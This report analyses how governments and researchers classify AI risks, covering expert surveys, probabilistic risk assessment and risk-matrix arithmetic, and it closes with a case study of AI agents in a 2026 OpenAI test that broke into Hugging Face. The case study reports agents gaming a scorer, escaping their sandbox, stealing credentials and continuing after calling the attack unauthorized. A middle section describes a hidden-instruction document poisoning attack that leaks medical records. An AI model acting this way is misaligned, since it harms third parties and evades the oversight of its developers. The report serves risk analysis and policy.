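The first risk causes at most 99 casualties. The second causes an average of at least 500,000 deaths, if the catastrophe takes that form. A hospital manager might reasonably prepare for the first because it is certain to happen, but a government would be making a serious mistake if it ranked the two equally.

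The numbering of the levels causes much of the problem. Each step up adds one to the score, but the harm may be a hundred or even ten thousand times greater. The British matrix keeps likelihood and impact separate, so a reader can distinguish a severe but unlikely risk from a minor but likely one.

Calculated from the published figures, the mean severity of non-catastrophic outcomes is about 3.2 for competitive dynamics and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. The experts apparently expected a race between AI developers to be less likely than dangerous capabilities to end in catastrophe, but to do slightly more harm otherwise. The gap in severity is small, and different groups of experts rated the two risks, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

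Averaging experts' estimates also hides their disagreements. An average estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe could mean that every expert said 20%, or that one in five was certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes.

The order changed again when all the experts chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, but only 27% of the experts chose them. Overreliance on AI came 8th in this vote and 20th by mean severity. The experts may have been worried about harms that the severity scale measures badly, or they may have been thinking of risks that were getting attention outside their field.

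### Why the 24 estimates do not add up to 89%

Anyone who reads that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may want to know the chance that at least one of them will. Suppose the 18 have exactly 10% each and the other six 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 catastrophes would be the product of the chances of avoiding each one, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be what is left:

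1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

That is 89% by 2030. With the estimates for the second scenario, the same calculation still gives about 80%. Saeri and colleagues point out that they did not assess this combined probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

One reason is that the categories overlap. In the study, a harm falls under weapons and cyber attacks if a person has to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both. Two experts who each gave one of these categories a 20% chance may have been thinking of the same attack.

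A single disaster can involve even more categories. For example, a company rushing to beat its rival might release a model without proper tests, with no regulator able to stop it, and a terrorist group might then use the model to make a virus more contagious. This would count as competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If experts gave each of the four a 10% chance because of this one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe would be 10%, but the formula for independent risks would give 34%.

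Even separate catastrophes may have a common cause. If AI models improve faster than expected, both cyber attacks and mass unemployment become more likely, and weak laws make nearly every risk on the list worse. In the most extreme case, the smaller risks would lead to catastrophe only when the largest one did. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The study can't determine this chance, because the experts' answers are compatible both with that figure and with figures above 89%.

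The study's supplement says the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, with each risk fitting only one category, but Slattery and colleagues, who built it, state that its domains are not mutually exclusive. Their account is more convincing because they had to place the borderline cases themselves. To estimate the total probability, it would be better to ask experts directly how likely at least one AI catastrophe is, using a definition that covers every cause.

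### How much weight the estimates can bear

The definition of catastrophe covers more than deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but experts could also have counted a loss of over $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy, even if no one died. Where several harms were possible, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech.

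Putting $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life. American government departments typically use more than $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their thresholds may not match, and suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

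A catastrophe also doesn't have to be a single event, because the question was how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". One participant who wrote about discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the period. British officials would not put such a slow loss on the matrix beside a pandemic. Some experts may have added up yearly losses while others imagined one enormous disaster, and the average combines their answers.

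The scale originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but people who tried out the survey pointed out that this was too low, as some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

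The experts may also have been too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risks, some of them volunteered for the survey, and they rated the subjects they work on. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but for events that kill about 800 million people, so the figures are not directly comparable with the survey's. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a difference of that size, such as between 10% and 1%, is considerable for a government deciding what to spend.

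The study also overlaps somewhat with the Australian survey, since Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors is among the study's many co-authors. Over two-thirds of the participants who named their type of employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and only 12 worked for governments. A group that includes people who build AI systems, study cyber security and advise on policy can still identify risks that a ministry has neglected. But its percentages are better evidence of which risks concern specialists than of how often catastrophes will happen.

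### From an AI system's abilities to a score

Experts in the Delphi study estimated the probability of a broad category, while probabilistic risk assessment starts with specific chains of events. Engineers developed it for machines whose failures are rare but very damaging, such as spacecraft and nuclear reactors. If a cooling pump fails one year in 100, and its backup then fails one time in 50, the reactor loses both pumps about once in 5,000 years. Engineers can estimate this rate even if no reactor of that type has ever lost both pumps.

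AI systems are harder to analyse in this way. Nobody can take a language model apart and look up the failure rate of each piece, and a capable system may get around a safeguard in a way its designers never considered. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment therefore use broad bands for likelihood and severity, and examine the system's properties instead of its parts.

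An assessment starts from four kinds of property, or "aspects":

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are what it can reach and use, such as the internet or a company's files.
- Impact domains are the areas of life in which it could do harm, such as health or the economy.

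Assessors take one aspect at a time and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, with the others unchanged. A model that knows a lot of biology but can only answer questions poses different dangers from one that can also order materials from a laboratory. Assessors consider harm from competence, when the system succeeds at something it shouldn't do, and from incompetence, when it fails at something it should do. This is close to Good Ancestors' distinction between unauthorised behaviour and unreliable actions. They then look for combinations of competence and incompetence, such as a system that is excellent at planning but doesn't understand a safety rule.

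For each danger, they build a pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate it with an attack on an AI system that looks up information in a store of documents. In the table the system belongs to an imaginary health insurer:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its own store |
| First hazard | A criminal submits a document with hidden instructions |
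| Intermediate step | The system accepts the document and stores it |
| Propagation | While answering an ordinary question, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Final hazard | It sends customers' medical records to the criminal |
| Impact domain | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can also work backwards from stolen records to the abilities and access that would make the theft possible. Working in both directions helps them find causes they would miss by working in only one.

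They then judge how likely and how severe the outcome is. With invented figures, there might be a 10% chance that a criminal tries this within a year, a 50% chance that the system stores the document, a 25% chance that it later follows the instructions, and a 20% chance that the records leave the company before anything blocks them. Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is:

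0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0025

That is 0.25% a year, or one year in 400. If the insurer required an employee to approve every outgoing file, and this reduced the last figure from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall to one year in 4,000. The insurer could not have worked out where to put this check from a single percentage for "AI misuse".

The assessors record their evidence and assumptions with each estimate. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card for the system and a matrix that counts the scenarios at each level of likelihood and severity. The matrix resembles the British one but covers a single AI system, and the system's developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator would normally produce it.

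Breaking a risk into steps can compound errors. If the insurer's assessors set each of the four figures at half its true value, the real chance is 16 times their estimate, or 4% a year. On the British scale, that would raise the likelihood score from 2 to 3. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands partly to avoid false precision. However, assessors who follow their procedure favour the highest reasonable estimate when they disagree, to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible for a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard, but a ministry that compared the result with a central estimate for floods would exaggerate the danger from AI.

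The method is also deliberately broad. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they let their categories overlap so that they miss fewer risks. Two pathways may therefore describe the same disaster, so anyone who adds them together has to check for overlap, as with the Delphi estimates.

A record of complete pathways has an advantage over both taxonomies, because people can group it in different ways later. A data protection regulator could classify the attack on the insurer under privacy and the police could classify it under cyber crime, and both would still see the same six steps. An official who has only a total for "AI misuse" can't recover the details of that attack.

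### Validation and official use

Nuclear regulators have long relied on probabilistic risk assessment, but their experience does not validate the version for AI. When Wisakanto and colleagues described their spreadsheet in 2025, it was an alpha version in its first user tests. Validating it would require showing that separate teams give the same AI system similar scores, and that systems with high scores cause more incidents than those with low ones. Showing the second could take years, and developers might replace the systems in the meantime.

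Slattery and colleagues recommend their repository to regulators, for example to define "high-risk" more precisely in laws such as the EU's AI Act. They do not name an official body that has adopted it. Wisakanto and colleagues wrote their spreadsheet for both regulators and companies. The British, American, European, Chinese and UN lists each have their own categories, and the Australian survey had five.

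Officials could still use the 24 subdomains to look for gaps in those lists without changing their structure. The British government's public entry on AI describes about a dozen harms, from fraud to energy use. Most fit easily into the MIT taxonomy, but none falls under its subdomains for AI that pursues its own goals or for multi-agent risks. Cabinet Office staff could make this comparison in an afternoon, then decide whether the omissions were deliberate.

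## What happens when different AI threats share one entry

The British government's list of chronic risks covers fraud, biological weapons and lost jobs in one AI entry, and the World Economic Forum asks people to rate "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as one risk. Grouping threats in one entry keeps a list short and can draw attention to their common causes. But an entry usually gets one likelihood, one scenario and one owner, which may suit some AI threats much better than others.

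### The arithmetic of a combined entry

Suppose officials want a single likelihood for two AI threats. One is misuse of a model's dangerous knowledge, with a 45% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. The other is loss of control, with a 15% chance. (These are the midpoints of two bands from the Australian survey.) The likelihood of the combined entry is the chance that at least one of them happens:

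P(misuse or loss of control) = P(misuse) + P(loss of control) − P(both)

The last term is there because cases in which both happen are already part of each of the first two. The result depends on how the threats are related:

| Relation between the threats | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control happens only if misuse does too | 15% | 45% |
| Independent | 0.45 × 0.15 = 6.75% | About 53% |
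| They never both happen | 0% | 60% |

A planner who sees only the 53% can't tell how much each threat contributes to it. Two independent threats would also give 53% if their probabilities were 33% and 30%, or 50% and 6%. Both threats deserve attention in the first case, but in the second, one accounts for nearly all the risk.

The British scoring system hides more because its top likelihood score, 5, covers everything from 25% up. Likelihoods of 45%, 53% and 60% all score 5, so adding loss of control to the misuse entry doesn't change the score. If the chance of loss of control later doubled to 30%, the combined figure would rise to about 62% and still score 5. In a separate entry, the score for loss of control would rise from 4 to 5, and that change would probably prompt questions.

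Combining severities is harder. Suppose, with invented costs, that the misuse would cost A$100 million and the loss of control A$30 billion. If the costs add up when both happen, the expected loss is:

0.45 × A$100 million + 0.15 × A$30 billion ≈ A$4.5 billion

Loss of control makes up 99% of the total expected cost, although it is only a third as likely as misuse. If officials multiplied the combined 53% likelihood by the larger cost, they would get A$16 billion, three and a half times the correct figure. With the smaller cost, they would get A$53 million, which is far too low. An average cost of about A$8.5 billion would give the right total, but neither threat is expected to cost that amount.

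### Choosing a countermeasure

With the same invented figures, a shared entry might mislead a minister who has money for only one safeguard. In this example, the minister could fund identity checks on users of AI models, which would halve the chance of misuse, or stricter limits on what AI agents can access, which would halve the chance of loss of control.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Loss of control | At least one | Expected loss |
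|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 15% | 53% | A$4.55 billion |
| Identity checks | 22.5% | 15% | 34% | A$4.52 billion |
| Limits on agents | 45% | 7.5% | 49% | A$2.30 billion |

The identity checks reduce the combined likelihood by 19 points and the limits on agents reduce it by 4, so the checks look more than four times as effective. But the checks reduce the expected loss by only about half a percent, while the limits on agents reduce it by half. The checks would reduce the expected loss more if the misuse were a biological attack that also cost A$30 billion. The minister needs the likelihood and cost of each threat to tell which case applies.

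Sometimes a safeguard against one threat makes another worse. For example, a bank might let an AI agent read and change files on all its computers to help it stop intruders quickly. This could reduce the damage intruders do, but it would also mean that a malfunctioning agent could change files on any of the bank's computers.

### What a matrix does to unequal risks

Officials lose further detail when they convert probabilities and losses into scores. Cox (2008) analyzed this mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples of such a reversal,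 involving fuel leaks and an American military standard.

Both problems occur with the British scales. A likelihood of 5–25% scores 4, as does an impact of 201–1,000 deaths. Risks that score 4 on both can therefore average anywhere from about 10 to 250 deaths. The scales can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 6% chance of 210 deaths has the same likelihood score as a 24% chance of 200 deaths and a higher impact score, but it averages about 13 deaths, against 48 for the other.

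Cox also found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random if the more likely risks tend to be less severe. AI threats may well follow this pattern. The Australian experts rated loss of control the least likely of their five threats but gave it a median severity of "catastrophic".

Separate entries have these problems too, but a shared entry adds to them. British officials plot some groups of sensitive risks at the average of their scores. If misuse scored 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and loss of control scored 4 and 5, the shared point would be at 4.5 and 3.5. Readers would see one likely and fairly serious risk, instead of a likely risk with modest impact and a less likely one with disastrous impact.

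Talbot (2018), writing for risk managers, accepts that matrices have many limitations but still finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and starting a discussion that is sometimes more valuable than the rating. This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in meetings, but it depends on participants discussing the individual threats, which they may not do if the matrix has only one AI entry. Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

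### Harms counted twice or not at all

Risk registers already cover many AI threats under cyber or CBRN attacks. If an AI entry covers them too, totals become unreliable because they count the same threats twice. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a biological attack, and that the attackers would use AI in a third of cases. The CBRN entry is 3% and the AI entry includes 1% for the same attacks, so adding the two gives 4%.

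The CBRN and AI teams could also make the opposite mistake, each assuming that the other has covered AI-assisted attacks. The total would then be 2%, although the country's actual risk is still 3%, and no one would plan for the missing 1%.

Something like this may have happened in the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which gives AI its own heading but doesn't mention it in the sections on cyber attacks and weapons.

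### Britain's single pandemic scenario

Covid-19 showed what can happen when planners let one scenario represent a varied danger. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had considered it one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concentrated on influenza. Hallett found that it did not adequately address prevention or the social and economic effects of the response, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Britain also lacked a system that it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate cases. The choice of scenario helps explain this gap, because influenza spreads so quickly that contact tracing is of limited use, whereas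 tracing can do more against a slower virus. A stockpile of influenza drugs was also no help against a coronavirus.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls influenza the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen and accepts that the focus on it was understandable. But even influenza pandemics differ greatly. The one that began in 1918 killed an estimated 228,000 people in the UK, while the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 had a smaller impact than a typical winter, so a plan for one would have been a poor fit for the other.

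NHS Providers (2024) lists five flaws that the Inquiry found in British risk assessment. The first is too much reliance on a single scenario. Hallett recommended replacing single worst-case scenarios with a wider range and considering how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it. She also recommended a pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to Pulse's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*.

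The UK government took up some of these changes in its July 2025 update on the Inquiry. It promised a review of its risk assessment method, starting late that year, which would look at how to give more prominence to variations of a risk and additional scenarios. It was also setting up a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that starts from the country's ability to respond and tests it against a broader range of scenarios. For AI, officials might test whether they could get a cloud provider to disconnect part of its service within an hour. That ability would matter whether a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent was using the machines.

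### Who owns a shared risk

Hallett also wanted the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, to lead preparation for emergencies that affect the whole country, rather than leaving it to a single department. The government agreed only in part. The Cabinet Office now co-leads such risks and has written an internal plan for each catastrophic one, including the point at which it would take over the response. But each risk still has a lead department, because the government believes that the people who work with a sector every day know it best and that duplicating their work would cause confusion.

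This division of labour is fairly clear for a national power cut. The energy department works with the system operator to restore electricity, the health department looks after hospitals, and the Cabinet Office coordinates. A broad AI entry has no obvious lead department. Health officials understand an engineered disease, cyber specialists understand a runaway agent, and neither group can do much about unemployment among young office workers. Whichever department owned the entry would need the others to do most of the work, and they might not see the risk as their responsibility.

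Britain already shows some sign of this problem. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the technology department's own register included loss-of-control scenarios, but he didn't name anyone responsible for them. However, splitting the entry could create the opposite problem. If an AI agent stole a pathogen's genetic sequence from a laboratory, three departments might each have a plan for only part of the incident.

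### Where the comparison with Covid-19 fails

Before 2020, British officials listed emerging infectious diseases separately from pandemic influenza, but they assumed that an outbreak of a new disease would stay small and did not consider one that became a pandemic. The Covid-19 precedent therefore gives only qualified support for splitting AI into more entries, because a separate entry is of little use if its scenario leaves out the dangerous case.

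Officials also had far more evidence about pandemics than they have about AI. They knew of several past influenza pandemics, as well as the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control over AI, so planners can't be confident that they have found even the main variations. More scenarios would help test a response, but some could be impossible.

The threats within an AI entry also differ more from each other than influenza does from Covid-19. Hospitals can use many of the same beds and ventilators for both diseases, but the responses to a fraud, a biological attack and a wave of redundancies would share very little equipment or staff. In this respect, a single scenario for AI would be even less suitable than the one for pandemics.

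Finally, Britain's AI entry has no worst-case scenario, so the immediate danger is having no plan for an AI emergency rather than a detailed plan for the wrong emergency.

### How people judge what a list leaves out

Most likelihood estimates for AI threats come from human judgement, so the wording of an entry may affect the estimates as well as how officials use them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their diagrams showed why a car might fail to start.

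One group of students saw six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, such as vandalism. Both groups estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged under each branch. The three psychologists gave the results again two years later, in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

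| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Shortened diagram (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

In the shortened diagram, "all other problems" includes the three missing branches, so it should have received 46.8%. The students gave it only 14% and moved most of the rest to the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did somewhat better, but still gave "other" 21.5% when it should have received 44.1%. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so their exact figures are uncertain.

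Psychologists have suggested several reasons. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow tested these three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). Trust could matter a great deal for an official risk register, because its readers expect the government to know what belongs there. Someone who reads about fraud and biased decisions in Britain's AI entry may not notice that loss of control is missing.

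Listing an event's causes can also change how likely the event seems. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually raises the estimate because it brings more possibilities to mind. They call this effect "unpacking". In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of American deaths had natural causes. Others estimated 18% for cancer, 22% for heart disease and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Doctors showed the same tendency when they estimated the likelihood of different diagnoses for a hypothetical emergency patient.

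The higher estimate can be the more accurate one. By the death rates in Slovic and colleagues' paper, disease caused about 92% of American deaths in the 1970s, so 73% was closer to the truth. But if people had already overestimated natural deaths, listing the types would have increased their error. For AI, there are no comparable death records to show which estimate is more accurate.

Unpacking a general AI entry into separate threats could also produce estimates that contradict each other. An expert might put the likelihood of misuse at 45% and loss of control at 15%, but put a general entry covering both at 40%. The chance of at least one happening can't be lower than the chance of misuse alone. An official who saw only the 40% would not notice the contradiction.

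More detail can also make a danger seem smaller. Karmarkar (2022) found that an outcome can seem less likely when people learn the separate, smaller probabilities of its causes, even if they also know the total. A register that divided a 20% risk of an AI disaster into five risks of 4% might therefore make readers less concerned. The effect of splitting a risk probably depends on whether people estimate the probabilities themselves or are given them.

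### The case for keeping AI threats together

Different AI threats can come from the same model. A new model that is much better at writing code may help a criminal attack a bank, help an AI agent get around its restrictions and replace some junior programmers. If three departments each track one of these effects, they may learn of the model separately without any of them realising how much has changed at once.

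Engineers have long called this problem common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems of a reactor because their cables ran too close together. If each system had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times, but that calculation doesn't hold if one fire can reach every cable.

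Separate entries of 45% for misuse and 15% for loss of control also don't give the chance of facing both. If the threats are independent, that chance is 6.75%. If loss of control happens only when misuse does too, it is 15%, more than twice as high. Officials who have to split one team of AI specialists between two emergencies would want to know which is right, but they can't work it out from the separate entries. If they also had the 53% chance of at least one threat, they could subtract it from the sum of the separate figures, 60%, and find that the chance of both is about 7%.

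Threats that come from the same models often share safeguards. Protecting a model against theft keeps it from both criminals and hostile states. Tests before release can reveal both dangerous knowledge and a tendency to ignore instructions. Suppose such a safeguard costs £10 million a year and reduces the expected annual loss from each of three threats by £4 million. If each threat had a different owner, none of them would pay for the safeguard alone, because the benefit to each would be only £4 million. An owner responsible for all three would buy it, because the total benefit would be £12 million.

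A short list is also easier to use. The British register already has 95 risks, each with a scenario and scores that officials have to keep up to date. Maintaining twelve AI entries would take time that could be spent preparing for floods. A local council with one emergency planner may get more from a single page about AI than from twelve, especially if it would respond to most AI threats in much the same way.

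A single entry also avoids double counting among the AI threats. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards and then loses control of it, the incident is both misuse and malfunction, but it counts only once towards the chance of "at least one AI disaster". The AI entry may still overlap with the cyber and CBRN entries.

British officials could keep AI under one heading with a few scenarios below it, each with its own score, much as they do for flooding. Most of the problems in the examples of misuse and loss of control come from merging the scores, which a shared heading doesn't require. The government would still have to choose one coordinator, and someone would have to keep several scenarios current.

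### The costs of splitting

Adding the probabilities of two AI threats, such as 45% and 15%, gives the chance that at least one will happen only if they can't both happen. Readers will be tempted to add them anyway once the threats have separate entries, and more categories can make the error larger. If experts give each of six entries a 20% chance because they have the same disaster in mind, the sum is 120%, although they think that disaster has a 20% chance. The categories in the international Delphi study overlap in a similar way.

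Splitting an entry can also make a threat look more important without any new evidence. In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. A department that wanted more money for AI might therefore benefit from listing cyber attacks by criminals separately from those by foreign states, even if it used the same defences against both.

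But splitting a risk into separate entries can remove it from a register. Suppose a register includes only risks with at least a 5% chance of happening. Officials estimate a 12% chance of a serious accident with an AI agent, then divide it equally between hospitals, banks, power companies and transport. If at most one of the four accidents can happen in the period, each has a 3% chance and falls below the threshold, so the register omits all four. Even without a threshold, the British likelihood score would drop from 4 for the combined risk to 3 for each part.

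Narrower entries also need more evidence. A researcher may be able to roughly estimate the risk of accidents with AI agents in general, but have no basis for estimating it for railways alone. Splitting the entry then replaces one uncertain number with four that look more precise but are even less reliable. Splitting makes more sense when officials can already describe how the parts differ, such as in who would respond or which safeguard would work.

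### How much of this researchers have shown for AI

None of these studies of risk matrices and human judgement was about AI. The evidence from AI lists and surveys is mostly about how the entries themselves overlap or differ, and says much less about what planners do with them:

| Effect | Evidence from AI | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A shared score hides differences | Australian experts gave five AI threats different likelihoods and severities | That officials spend money badly as a result |
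| Overlapping entries inflate totals | Categories in the Delphi study could include the same attack | How much the overlap raised the estimates |
| Harms fall between entries | American cyber and weapons sections omit AI | That the separate AI heading caused the omission |
| Ownership becomes unclear | A British minister named no owner for loss-of-control scenarios | That a broad entry is the reason |
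| One scenario leads to poor preparation | None; the precedent is Covid-19 | That AI planners would make the same mistake |
| The division of a list changes judgements | None; the experiments used cars, deaths and diagnoses | The size and direction of the effect for AI |

The arithmetic needs no experiment. A combined likelihood of 53% conceals the same information whether it refers to AI or to burst pipes.

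Researchers could test fairly cheaply how a shared entry affects planners. They could give a random half of a group of emergency planners a single AI entry and the other half separate entries for misuse, malfunction and societal harm, based on the same evidence. Each planner would divide an imaginary £100 million between safeguards, then face a simulated incident that neither version described. The researchers could compare how much damage each group prevented and how long it took to decide who was in charge.

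## One incident under each classification: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI and an outside team published detailed reports in August, so the same facts can be tried in six of the schemes that governments and researchers use. The attack fits well in only one of them, the list of five threats from the Australian survey.

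### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, took login credentials, copied four private collections of code and read a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part.

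In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their counts are estimates because they had only six days at OpenAI and needed AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that it cut nothing important without a note.

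The harm was small for an attack of this size. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited financial harm and no physical injury. The agents altered some of Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached its live service.

Both August reports trace the attack to agents that wanted a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible or that no model had ever solved, and they kept looking for another way to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were not aiming to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break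 things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around.

The agents showed some awareness of the limits, though. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

### Where each scheme would put the attack

The placements below come from applying each scheme's published wording to the facts in the August reports. The bodies behind the schemes did not make these placements.

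| Scheme | Where the attack would go | Reason | What the scheme mainly sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | No close match; the nearest entry is a cyber attack on data infrastructure | Intruders took data, but the British scenario is a malicious attack with far worse effects | Consequences, and whether the harm is sudden or slow |
| CISA's infrastructure guidelines | Attack using AI for Hugging Face; failure of design or use for OpenAI | AI agents did the hacking because a test went wrong | AI's part in the harm |
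| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction, under reliability | Nobody intended the harm, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down | Cause |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control and cyber offence | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, and their attack was sophisticated | Type of large-scale danger |
| Australian survey | Unauthorised AI behaviour | The agents were competent and exceeded their authority | How the AI departed from its instructions |
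| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, intentional, before deployment | The break-in was a deliberate step towards the agents' goal, during a test | Actor, intent and time |

The attack fits the British classification least well. The government published the current register on 14 July, a day after the attack ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The register's scenario for data infrastructure is an attack on British data centres that could take weeks to repair. Infosecurity Magazine reports that such an attack could cause up to 200 deaths and cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The attack on Hugging Face was far less severe. The government's separate entry on AI as a chronic risk includes cyber attacks, but mainly those in which AI helps a person.

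The attack counts as loss of control under the EU Code but not under the Safety Report, which uses a narrower definition that requires there to be no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI had such a path. It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, although they found one more version six days later. Nobody used this path during the attack because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended, about a week before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

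"Reliability" is also an odd label for the attack, because the same heading covers a chatbot that gets a date wrong. An official who saw only the heading would not know that hundreds of agents had worked together to break into a company.

The MIT codes depend on whose point of view the coder takes. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", and its staff did not intend them. But Slattery and colleagues define intent by whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the agents expected to get into Hugging Face's systems. A coder who regarded OpenAI as the cause would choose "human" and "unintentional" instead. The timing code is also debatable, since the research model was unreleased but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market.

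### A cyber attack that no person ordered

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

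An analyst classifying the attack by its cause on 17 July would probably have chosen misuse, assuming that a criminal group or a foreign state was running the agent. By 21 July the same analyst would have changed the classification to malfunction, although the damage had not changed. A classification by harm would have been correct from the first day, because Hugging Face had lost credentials and private data and had to replace the credentials regardless of who had taken them.

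Prevention still depended on the cause, and OpenAI stopped the test once it understood that its own agents were responsible.

The lack of an attacker would also complicate a British score. If officials put the chance of a serious break-in by runaway agents at 2% a year, the chance over the two years used for attacks would be about 4%, which scores 3 for likelihood. Over the five years used for accidents, it would be almost 10%, which scores 4. Officials would therefore have to decide whether such an event is an attack or an accident before they could place it on the matrix.

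### A test that failed in several ways

The attack is harder to classify because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack practice targets, and they went on to attack a real company. The effect on Hugging Face did not depend on whether the models were on sale, but someone who reads only that the incident happened "before deployment" might imagine a contained laboratory accident.

The attack depended on at least three failures. The agents pursued a high score by means nobody had approved, which is a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. OpenAI's test environment didn't contain them. Hugging Face's systems had flaws the agents could exploit, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet. Agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have done little harm in an insecure test environment, and a secure environment would have kept even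 badly behaved agents away from Hugging Face.

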